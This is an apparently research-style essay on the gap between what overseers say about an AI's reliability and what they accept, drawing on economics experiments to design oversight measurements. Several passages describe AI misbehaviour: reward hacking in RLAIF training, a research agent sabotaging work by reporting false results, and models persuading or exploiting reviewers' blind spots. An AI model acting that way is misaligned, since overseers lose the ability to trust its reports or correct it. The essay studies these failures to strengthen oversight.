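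Alempaki and colleagues tested whether thinking a game through first would help people act on their stated beliefs. The 100 students in the experiment ranked the possible outcomes of each game, including what the other player would get, and then estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each move. Both sets of answers stayed on the screen while the students chose their own moves. Only 54% of their choices were best responses to their estimates. Mistakes were less common when they cost more, but the average mistake still cost £2 in expected winnings, in games where the highest payoff was £10.

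The rankings also helped test whether players had other motives. A choice that looks wrong for someone who cares only about her own money may be right for someone who dislikes unequal outcomes. When Alempaki and colleagues used each student's own ranking in place of the money, the share of best responses rose from 54% to 57%. Among the 44 students who disliked inequality, it rose from 54% to 61%. Allowing for a standard form of risk aversion made no difference on average, although students tended to avoid the best response when it could lead to the lowest payoff in the game. The students' measured values therefore explained little of the inconsistency. It is rare for researchers to measure values separately, as they did here, instead of choosing values that would make the decisions look rational.

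Another 94 students chose moves without ranking outcomes or stating beliefs, and their choices did not differ significantly from those of the first group. Without stated beliefs, there is no way to measure how often they chose the best response, or to tell whether the display made the first group more consistent. Still, the first group's results show that consistency can remain low when people have their own probabilities in front of them.

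That somewhat weakens the hope that showing a reviewer her stated probability beside the approve button would improve oversight. But the students had to combine three probabilities with nine payoffs to find their best move, while a reviewer who knows that she should approve only above 90% has to compare two numbers.

Random mistakes probably don't fully explain the mismatch between stated beliefs and choices. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model that allowed for noise in both, and still rejected the hypothesis that they were consistent.

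### Beliefs that change between questions

Wolff and Folli propose that people are often unsure of their own probabilities. An overseer might think that an AI's summary of a contract is 85% likely to be right, then remember an odd clause and lower her estimate to 60%, then decide that the clause doesn't matter. Her answer depends on when someone asks, even though she has learned nothing new.

In their model, a person's belief is a spread of possible probabilities. Whenever she needs one, she draws a value at random from the spread and acts as if it were her settled opinion. She makes one draw for her choice and another for her report. Let ε be the chance that a draw falls on the other side of the threshold from her average belief. With two options, the report and the choice will agree with probability

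(1 − ε)² + ε²

because they match if neither draw falls on the other side or if both do. An ε of only 14% is enough to reduce agreement to 76%, the rate that Nyarko and Schotter observed. Nobody in this model chooses carelessly or reports dishonestly.

In the main experiment by Wolff and Folli, 55 participants each made 24 choices among four labelled boxes. They won €7 if their box differed from the one chosen by a randomly selected participant in an earlier study, so their best response was the box they thought that person was least likely to have chosen. Before choosing, they saw the choices of up to 360 earlier participants. Wolff and Folli expected participants' choices to match their beliefs more often when they had more information, but the rate stayed at about 68%.

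They devised their model after this result. It predicts that information makes people surer when it supports what they already thought and less sure otherwise. The data fit this prediction. Consistency rose with the number of earlier choices shown when the reported belief and the information pointed to the same box, and fell when they pointed to different boxes.

This evidence has a weakness, because the reported belief is used both to sort the cases into groups and to measure consistency with the participant's choice. A participant who enters her probabilities carelessly is likely to contradict both the information and her own choice. When the screen shows hundreds of earlier choices, carelessness is one of the likelier reasons for a report that contradicts them. Careless reports could therefore produce much the same pattern even if participants were not uncertain about their beliefs.

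In a second, more convincing experiment, Wolff and Folli asked for each belief twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information in between. Participants often gave different answers, and the model predicted when they would. How people turn beliefs into choices can't explain these differences, because the experiment compared two reports of the same belief.

### When asking changes the choice

Asking people for a probability may also change what they do. Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, tested this with a lopsided game. The row player won $3.80 if she chose "up" and her partner chose "left", and 20 cents if she chose "down" and her partner chose "right". Otherwise she won nothing and her partner won 20 cents. In a single round, she should choose "up" if she thinks "left" is more than 5% likely (L = 1 and M = 19).

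Pairs of students played 36 rounds of a game. One group only played. A second group also guessed their partner's next move before each round, but weren't paid for their guesses. A third group stated a probability instead and earned money for accuracy under a scoring rule.

Rutström and Wilcox found that row players who stated probabilities chose differently in the first 12 rounds from those who simply played (p = .04 or .055, depending on the test), but they detected no difference in the last 12. They also estimated the row players' initial beliefs from their choices. Those who simply played acted as though "left" had a probability of 89%, but their partners chose it 40% of the time in the first round. Those who stated probabilities acted as though it had a probability of 45%, and their partners chose it 35% of the time. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that being asked for probabilities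 made players more realistic from the beginning, whereas the others had to learn from experience.

Asking for an unpaid guess had no detectable effect, and neither procedure detectably affected the partners, whose payoffs were not lopsided. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that a large prize attracts people to "up" automatically, and that stating a probability makes them think about whether they are likely to win it. They offered this explanation after seeing the results. The two procedures also differed in several ways, including payment, the fineness of the scale and the amount of instruction, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

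Most other experiments have found little effect. Schotter and Trevino's (2013) review, *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, concludes that asking for beliefs doesn't seem to disturb behaviour much. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects. Nyarko and Schotter reran their game without asking for beliefs and judged that players behaved the same way, although one of their two overall tests indicated a difference (p = .015). Rutström and Wilcox point out that they used simulations to choose a game that would reveal such an effect if there was one, and that most other researchers had not.

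Lopsided payoffs are common in oversight, where a correct output may save a reviewer a day of work. If stating a probability makes reviewers think harder about such outputs, they will accept fewer wrong ones in an experiment that requires probabilities than in ordinary work. Experimenters can check for this effect by asking for a probability on a random half of the outputs and comparing acceptance rates between the halves.

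Rutström and Wilcox also found that stated beliefs aren't always the best guide to choices. They estimated row players' beliefs from the history of play, using a more flexible method than Nyarko and Schotter's. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the row players' choices, compared with 0.21 for the players' stated probabilities. The difference is small and the evidence for it is modest, but it is in the opposite direction to Nyarko and Schotter's result.

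### When the payment changes the report

Under the Brier score, people who dislike risk can end up reporting probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. Many economists therefore use the *binarized scoring rule*, in which a better score gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. A person who wants the best chance of winning should report her true belief, whatever her attitude to risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their beliefs truthfully. They told participants the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked for that probability, so participants already knew the correct answer. This table shows the chance of winning $8 when the probability of red was 80%.

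| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of a true belief of 80% raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if the urn is red. Overall, the false report lowers the chance of winning by 1 point. Someone who compares the two columns without weighting them by their probabilities may well prefer the lower report.

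Participants who saw these numbers often gave false reports, which tended towards 50%. When Danz and colleagues withheld the numbers, false reports were much less common and had no systematic direction. A third group learned the numbers gradually through feedback, and false reports became more common as they did. Giving people a calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the tendency towards 50%, but many reports were still false.

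Danz and colleagues then offered people the same pairs of lotteries without asking for any belief, and most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. This suggests that people were confused or put off by the payments rather than by the question about probability.

The distortion can change what researchers conclude about the link between belief and action. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men chose to enter a competition more often than women did. When participants didn't see the payment numbers, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more of them entered. Showing participants the numbers eliminated the gap in reported confidence, and confidence no longer helped explain who entered. Men entered more often in both versions.

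But reports that drift towards the centre can't explain most of the inconsistency in the games. Drift creates a false contradiction only if it moves a report across the threshold. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, where the threshold is 40%, this can happen only when the true belief is below 40%, and mainly when it is just below. If the belief is above 40%, a report that drifts towards 50% stays above the threshold. In the four-box task, moving every probability part of the way towards 25% leaves the least likely box least likely, so the best response stays the same.

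The drift could matter much more for an overseer. Suppose she approves an output only if she believes it is at least 90% likely to be right. If she believes an output is 95% likely to be right but reports 85%, her reasonable approval will seem to contradict her report. The obvious precaution is to pay overseers for accuracy, tell them that honest reports serve them best, and leave out the table of payments.

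### When the form changes the report

The layout of a question can shift the answer even when the payment is well designed. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, asked people how likely they were to rank first in a randomly formed group of four. Some divided 100% between ranking first and not ranking first, while others divided it among all four ranks. On average, people gave themselves a 38% chance of ranking first on the two-part form and 22% on the four-part form. The true average has to be 25%, so only the two-part form makes people look overconfident.

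Zihlmann's explanation is that people mix what they believe with a default that divides the probability equally among the options on the form:

report = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

The default is 50% on the first form and 25% on the second. If both groups hold the same beliefs on average and give the default the same weight, the 16-point difference in reports comes entirely from the 25-point difference in defaults. The weight α is then 16/25 = 0.64, and we can solve for the belief:

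(38% − 0.64 × 50%) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 17%

The four-part form gives the same 17%. On this calculation, people were underconfident, although neither form showed it directly. The result depends on α being the same for both forms. Dividing by 0.36 also nearly triples any sampling error, and only 101 people took part.

Zihlmann found the same kind of shift outside the laboratory. Sports bettors gave a team an average 38% chance of winning on one form and 46% on another. In a survey by the German central bank, households gave a 6% chance that annual inflation would be between −2% and 2% on one form and 9% on the other. Sports bettors are used to betting on uncertain events, so the effect isn't confined to students answering unfamiliar questions.

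Across the four datasets, the corrected beliefs predicted outcomes and people's own choices or yes-or-no judgments better than the original reports did. This is some evidence that people have more stable beliefs than their reports suggest, and that they act on those beliefs.

The formula also implies that if α is the same for everyone, reports vary less than beliefs do. An investor who raises her reported chance of a good year by 5 points may have raised her real estimate by 10. Her investments will then seem to respond too strongly to her reports. Random error in the reports makes the response look weaker. So if investors' portfolios respond only weakly to their stated expectations, a fixed pull towards the default can't be the reason.

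An oversight form that offers "correct" and "incorrect" has a default of 50% for "correct", while one that offers "correct", "minor error", "major error" and "unusable" has a default of 25%. If overseers gave the default a weight of only 0.2, a belief of 95% would become 86% on the first form and 81% on the second. Two laboratories could report different confidence in the same AI solely because they used different forms.

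### Applying the test to an overseer

An overseer who states a probability and then approves or rejects an output faces a choice much like Player 1's. Experimenters can count how many of her decisions fit her stated probabilities, but the count depends heavily on the threshold they set for acceptance. The invented overseer who reviewed 20 answers accepted all ten that she rated at 90%, all five at 70% and one of the five at 30%. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and 19 of her 20 decisions fit. If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 80% and only 14 fit.

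In a game, the printed payoffs roughly settle this question. In an oversight experiment, the researchers have to set the stakes and make the overseer care about them. They also need a suitable baseline, because an overseer who gave the same probabilities but approved everything without thinking would still be consistent on 15 of the 20 outputs at equal stakes, since she rated those 15 above 50%.

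Games pose some difficulties that oversight doesn't. A player must predict someone who is trying to predict her, while an overseer usually judges a finished output that won't change in response to her decision. Rutström and Wilcox's players also had reasons to think about later rounds. Choosing "up" too often would teach a partner to choose "right", so a player could sensibly choose "down" even when "up" had the better odds in that round. An overseer has no such reason to reject a good output, unless her decisions train the model.

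The mismatch that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker describe could still occur if the AI has been trained to win approval. An overseer might take that incentive into account when she states how likely an output is to be right, but take the output at face value when she decides whether to approve it. Reminding her of the incentive on the decision screen would test this. If she then rejected more outputs but her stated probabilities stayed the same, she had probably been leaving the incentive out of her decisions.

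Uncertainty about one's own belief is likely to affect overseers too, and researchers could measure it by adapting the experiment in which Wolff and Folli asked for each belief twice. They would ask an overseer for the same probability twice, far enough apart that she doesn't repeat a number she remembers, and count how often both answers fall on the same side of her threshold. If Wolff and Folli's model is right, her probability and her decision should agree about as often as the two probabilities do. If the two probabilities agreed on 90% of outputs but a probability and a decision agreed on only 70%, unstable beliefs would explain only part of the inconsistency. The researchers could then look for other causes in the differences between stating a probability and making a decision, such as pressure to approve or the extra work that follows a rejection.

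## Which measure supports which safety conclusion

Suppose a developer records how much its overseers say they trust an AI and which of its answers they accept, and the two don't match. For example, the overseers might report doubts about the AI but approve most of its wrong answers. The developer still has to decide whether the oversight works, and could judge by what the overseers accept, by what they say, or by whichever looks worse.

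### Going by behaviour

The argument for going by behaviour has three premises.

1. An AI's output can do harm, or shape a model in training, only if an overseer accepts it.
2. An overseer's mistakes therefore matter to the extent that she accepts wrong outputs.
3. Her false acceptance rate in an experiment is a good estimate of her rate at work.

If these are true, the false acceptance rate should settle the matter, and stated confidence is useful only as a clue to it.

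The first premise holds when a reviewer approves work directly, but fails when a program acts on her stated probability. The second premise ignores errors that she neither accepts nor reports, which can still mislead the next person who reads the file. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had AI models act as judges in court cases where counsel's material contained a planted error. The judges adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), far below the 20% that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for a substantive failure. But under ordinary instructions, the judges explicitly corrected the error only 9% of the time. A prompt that stated their obligation raised this to 25% without changing how often they adopted the error.

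The third premise is the weakest. In an experiment the stakes are usually small, errors are common, and the overseer knows it is a test. At work she may see one error in a thousand outputs, late in a long day. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision. AI judges don't get tired, but their behaviour depends on how they interpret their instructions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions for illegitimate shortcuts. Two each flagged about 26%, and the third flagged 46% because it treated stricter rules as permission to flag more.

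Researchers can partly correct for such differences. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general readiness to accept. In the simplest version, right outputs make a better impression on average than wrong ones, and the overseer accepts whatever impresses her more than some cutoff. Her ability is

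d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(false acceptance rate)

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. If she accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones in an experiment, d′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8. Suppose she is more lenient at work and accepts 98% of right outputs. With the same ability, she would accept about 60% of wrong ones, twice the rate in the experiment.

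This correction works for leniency but not for inattention, because a reviewer who stops reading has a d′ of zero. That is a good reason to test overseers under working conditions, but little reason to stop measuring what they accept.

### Going by statements

The argument for going by statements also has three premises.

1. An overseer sometimes detects that an AI is unreliable and accepts its output anyway.
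2. What she says can reveal what she has detected.
3. Developers can collect statements before any harm occurs, and without knowing the right answers.

Low stated confidence should then count as a warning even when acceptance looks fine. An experiment by Jones and colleagues provides some evidence for the first two premises. Students noticed that a bad adviser made more errors but followed it just as often.

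Some protocols use stated confidence directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument a developer could make for the safety of a system trained through debate. In the form of debate it considers, one AI breaks a conclusion into subclaims and another states a probability for each. Small errors in those probabilities can add up. If a conclusion needs 20 independent subclaims to be true, stating 99% for each gives it an 82% chance, and stating 97% gives it 54%. Buhl and colleagues therefore need to assume that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome, and they have no evidence for this yet. Where the assumption fails, the protocol should return no answer, which would make it less useful but not unsafe.

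The main objection to the second premise is that an overseer who says "somewhat unsure" about everything loses nothing and protects herself if an output turns out to be wrong. A proper scoring rule helps, but gives her little reason to avoid small misreports. A persuasive AI is a harder problem. Consultancy made human judges more confident without making them more accurate, so high confidence is least informative when the AI argues well for a wrong answer.

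A defender of statements can reply that doubt is more useful than assurance, since a mistaken doubt leads to one extra check, while a mistaken assurance could lead to the release of a dangerous system. This is a good reply if overseers doubt wrong outputs more often than right ones. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and an overseer expresses doubt about 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. An output she doubts then has a 7.5% chance of being wrong, nearly four times the overall rate. If she doubts 40% of both, an output she doubts is no more likely to be wrong than any other. To find out whether she doubts wrong outputs more often, the developer needs outputs it already knows to be right or wrong, so the third premise applies to collecting statements but not to validating them.

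### Letting the worse measure decide

Each measure can miss a failure that the other would detect, and missing a failure usually does more harm than an unnecessary delay. A cautious developer might therefore require good results on both.

To apply this rule, the developer needs a common unit, which confidence in individual outputs provides but trust ratings don't. If an overseer gives each accepted output a probability p of being right, the number of accepted errors she should expect is the sum of 1 − p over those outputs. The developer can compare this with the number implied by the overseer's false acceptance rate.

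The rule can also reject sound oversight. If each test wrongly fails a sound procedure 10% of the time, and the tests fail independently, a rule that requires passing both will reject the procedure 19% of the time, or 41% with five such tests. Rejection can also reduce safety, because the developer may replace the procedure with something worse. A rule that treated every mismatch as a failure would also penalise careful users who trust an AI but still check its output, as many students in the study by Chiatti and colleagues planned to do.

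A second measure doesn't help much against persuasive errors. Suppose each test misses 20% of unsound procedures. If the misses are independent, only 4% of unsound procedures pass both tests. But an argument that persuades an overseer makes her both confident and willing to approve. If every miss has this cause, 20% still pass both. Requiring both tests mainly protects against overseers who have doubts and approve anyway.

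Behaviour is the best default of the three measures because accepting a wrong output is the step closest to the harm. But some safety conclusions depend on other steps.

| Conclusion | Measures it needs |
| --- | --- |
| These verdicts are safe to train on | False acceptance of errors the model could learn to make, measured repeatedly during training |
| This system is safe to release | An upper bound on false acceptance, the system's error rate, and the number of errors that would cause serious harm |
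| A confidence cutoff sends the right cases to a person | The share of wrong outputs above the cutoff, and the person's false acceptance rate below it |
| Weighting votes by confidence improves a panel | Each voter's calibration, and the correlation between voters' errors |
| Overseers are aware of automation bias, as EU law intends | What they know and say, plus false acceptance if the claim is that awareness helps |

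### Labels for training

Buhl and colleagues expect human judges' random errors to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and her mistakes are random, right answers still receive four times the reward on average. But if she accepts 90% of wrong answers that come with a long derivation, those answers receive more reward than right ones. Training will then produce more of them, even if they were at first too rare to affect her false acceptance rate much.

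Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They ran the judge eight times on each solution and used the share of runs that accepted it as the reward, so the reward also measured the judge's confidence. When the judge saw only the solution, rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. When an AI critic argued against each solution, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

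A developer who saw only the rewards would have thought the first training run was going well. Kenton and colleagues knew it was not because they had the right answers, which they kept out of the training. They also found that the critic needed a word limit, because without one it wrote at length and won almost every debate. Developers therefore need to measure how often the judge accepts right solutions as well as wrong ones.

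AI judges may already err towards accepting answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. This is a share of errors, not a false acceptance rate, and it would rise if more of the answers were wrong.

A false acceptance rate measured before training can quickly go out of date. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions. That share depends on which questions we count. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally see, debaters trained to win might learn to ask questions mostly from that 1%. Developers can see which questions the trained debaters ask, so they can test people on those.

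One commenter asks how anyone could verify ε when nobody has the right answers. A reply suggests giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, which could at least narrow it down. Another suggestion is to design for a larger and larger ε until the system stops making progress, then reduce it slightly. That would find the largest ε a developer can design for while still making progress, but it wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

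### Release decisions

Buhl and colleagues' safety case concerns an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work, for example by reporting false results. The developer must show that the agent will make too few harmful errors for sabotage to succeed. This depends on the agent's error rate (also called ε, but distinct from the human judge's ε), the number of actions it takes, and the number of bad actions sabotage would require.

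For example, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires 40 bad actions. The developer should expect ten errors, and if they are independent, the chance of 40 or more is below one in a billion. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the true error rate is 1%. At that rate the agent would make about 100 errors, so the overall chance of 40 or more is about 5%. Nearly all the risk comes from uncertainty about the error rate, so a release decision needs an upper bound or a full probability distribution, as Buhl and colleagues propose, not only a best estimate.

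The bound on the agent's error rate depends on a bound on systematic human error. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating human error from trial debates on questions with known answers, which would give an estimate based on verdicts. They acknowledge that nobody knows what level of error would be low enough.

A release decision also rests on someone's stated judgment of how likely the system is to be safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, want this probability to be calibrated, but argue that correlated evidence can make it far too high. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about once in a thousand times. If there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that lets it through, it passes all ten at least 10% of the time. Developers can't check the calibration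 of such judgments in the usual way, because they make few of them and a single mistake could be catastrophic.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that developers tend to use alignment safety cases to justify a finished system, while safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life. On that view, developers should keep measuring false acceptance after release, when overseers have become used to the system.

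### Escalation below a confidence cutoff

Many oversight systems accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. For this, the system must give wrong verdicts lower confidence than right ones. The confidence doesn't need to be calibrated if the developer sets the cutoff using labelled cases like those the system will handle.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) calls a wrong decision that takes effect without review a silent error. The system it proposes made two errors and sent both to a person, while two comparison systems made five and six errors and flagged none. This result is encouraging but based on very little data. A system can also avoid silent errors by flagging everything, so the share of cases it flags matters too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76%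 reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

The person who receives the escalated cases will also make mistakes. If s is the share of wrong outputs above the cutoff and f is her false acceptance rate on those below it, the share of wrong outputs that take effect is

s + (1 − s)f.

If a confidence cutoff misses 10% of errors, and 30% of the errors it escalates are accepted anyway, then 37% of all errors are accepted. A developer who reported only that the cutoff catches 90% of errors would leave out most of these, the 27% that were escalated and then accepted. The developer must also measure the false acceptance rate on escalated cases, because they are harder than average.

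Escalating to a stronger model may not help with confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge called Jev was confident but wrong and three more capable models had also given verdicts. In 82 of them, the median verdict of the three was the same wrong answer. In some of these cases, the answer key may have been wrong and the judges right. Where the key was right, a confidence cutoff would have let the errors through, and a second opinion would have confirmed them.

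### Votes weighted by confidence

Calibration matters more when confidence determines how much each vote counts. If voters make independent errors, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters. But if a 60% voter claims to be 99% sure, she gets a weight of 4.6 and outvotes two voters who honestly report 90%.

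Independence is often a poor assumption for AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation ρ between errors in panels made up of a single model. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. If every pair of votes has the same correlation, n votes are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Seven votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 votes. Mixing model families didn't restore independence either.

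Carro and colleagues found that, after a debate, panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 62.1% of the time with weighted voting and 56.3% with plain voting. The weighted panels had been right 63.1% of the time before the debate, so debating did not improve their accuracy. A developer who wants to defend weighted voting should compare it with plain voting on the same cases and check whether the panel's false acceptance rate falls along with its overall error rate.

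### The duty of human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the compliance deadline for the main group of high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027 and that the oversight duties are unchanged.

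Awareness is a state of mind, so overseers' statements are direct evidence for this duty, which is unusual among the conclusions here. A provider could ask overseers to estimate how often the system is wrong on different kinds of case, and compare their answers with its actual error rates. But awareness doesn't guarantee that overseers will resist the system's advice. Some of the students whom Jones and colleagues told about an adviser's errors still followed its advice. A company needs a false acceptance rate to claim that its oversight works, and not only that its overseers know the risk.

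*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. A behavioural test could help. If the same overseers accept more errors under one employer's deadlines than another's, the working conditions are a more likely cause than lack of awareness. The Act already makes organisations that use high-risk systems responsible for their overseers' competence, training, authority and support, so such a test could fit within existing duties.

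### A worked safety estimate

Suppose a developer gives an overseer 300 outputs, 240 of them correct and 60 with planted errors. (All figures in this example are invented.) She accepts 228 of the correct outputs and none of the outputs with planted errors.

Her false acceptance rate might still be above zero. If it is f, and her decisions are independent, the chance that she accepts none of the 60 errors is (1 − f)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

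f = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

If a reviewer accepts none of 60 planted errors, the upper bound on her true acceptance rate is 4.9% at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate she would have had less than a 5% chance of accepting none. For n planted errors with none accepted, the bound is approximately 3/n, which gives 5% here.

The number of accepted errors to expect in deployment is

outputs × error rate × false acceptance rate.

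If the overseer reviews 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong, she will face 200 errors. At the upper bound, she would accept about ten of them. A developer who could tolerate only five would need an upper bound of 2.5% on the share of errors accepted, which takes about 120 planted errors with none accepted.

Suppose the developer had only her stated confidence, which averaged 97% for the outputs she accepted. Taken at face value, this means 3% of accepted outputs are wrong. In deployment she would accept about 9,310 right outputs, and 3% of that is 279, more than the 200 errors that exist. The prediction is too high because one in five test outputs was wrong, and her stated confidence presumably reflected that rate.

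Bayes' rule can correct for the difference. Before she reads an output, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1 in the test and 49 to 1 in deployment, so her odds should be 12.25 times higher in deployment. If she states 97% confidence in every accepted output, or about 32 to 1, the corrected odds are 396 to 1. About 0.25% of accepted outputs would then be wrong, or 23 in all.

A second overseer states the same confidence as the first and accepts the same share of correct outputs, but the AI's arguments persuade her to accept half of the planted errors.

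| | First overseer | Second overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs accepted | 228 of 240 | 228 of 240 |
| Planted errors accepted | 0 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Stated confidence in accepted outputs | 97% | 97% |
| Accepted errors predicted from stated confidence | 23 | 24 |
| Accepted errors estimated from false acceptance | 0 (upper bound 10) | 100 (upper bound 122) |

Stated confidence gives almost the same prediction for both overseers, although the second would accept about 100 errors. Checking her calibration would reveal the problem, because 12% of the outputs she accepted in the test were wrong, while her stated confidence implied 3%. But that check requires the planted errors, and a developer who has planted errors can measure false acceptance directly.

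The upper bound covers only chance variation in the test. It applies to real errors only if they are as easy to catch as planted ones, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Training an AI to win approval concentrates its mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to notice. An AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. If the first overseer always accepted a tenth of the real errors and accepted the rest at the 4.9% bound, she would let through about 29, almost three times the original estimate.

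The calculation also treats her decisions as independent. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, the interval for planted errors was 2.0% to 3.9% after accounting for many rulings being on the same case. Treating all 3,832 rulings as independent would have given an interval of about 2.4% to 3.4%, a little over half as wide.

### A design that makes a gap interpretable

To explain a gap between statements and behaviour, an experiment needs both a stated probability and a separate decision for every output.

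The stakes in an experiment should match those at work. To set the acceptance threshold, the experimenters should state how much worse a wrong acceptance is than a wrong rejection and base overseers' pay on that ratio. Small payments can't reproduce the pressure of a manager's deadline, so it is also worth planting some errors in ordinary work, with a safeguard that stops those errors from taking effect.

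The planted errors should come from several sources. Experts can supply real mistakes they found in earlier outputs, and a model trained to win approval can supply persuasive ones. Some errors should be in problems the overseer couldn't solve herself, since AI judges in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* missed shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. Researchers should report false acceptance separately for each source, because an average could hide a source whose errors she nearly always accepts. They should also present some errors at their natural frequency. If 2% of outputs contain an error, a sample of 60 errors requires 3,000 outputs, so most experiments will have to make errors more frequent and check on a smaller sample whether this changes the results.

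A randomly chosen group of overseers should accept or reject outputs without stating any probability. Comparing them with overseers who do state one shows whether being asked for a probability changes their decisions. Reliably distinguishing a false acceptance rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 planted errors in each group.

The results for planted errors can then point to different causes and remedies.

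| Stated probability that the planted errors are right | False acceptance | False acceptance in the group not asked | Likely explanation | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Similar | The AI persuaded them | Better evidence, or a critic |
| Low | High | Similar | They had doubts but approved anyway | Make rejection easier |
| Low | Low | Higher | Stating a probability made them more careful | Ask for it at work too |
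| High | Low | Similar | They reject outputs for reasons other than doubt | Check how many right outputs they reject |

The developer should decide before the experiment what false acceptance rate would count as failure, based on how many accepted errors it can tolerate. The 20% limit for the AI judges in court cases would have allowed 40 of the 200 errors in the worked estimate to take effect.
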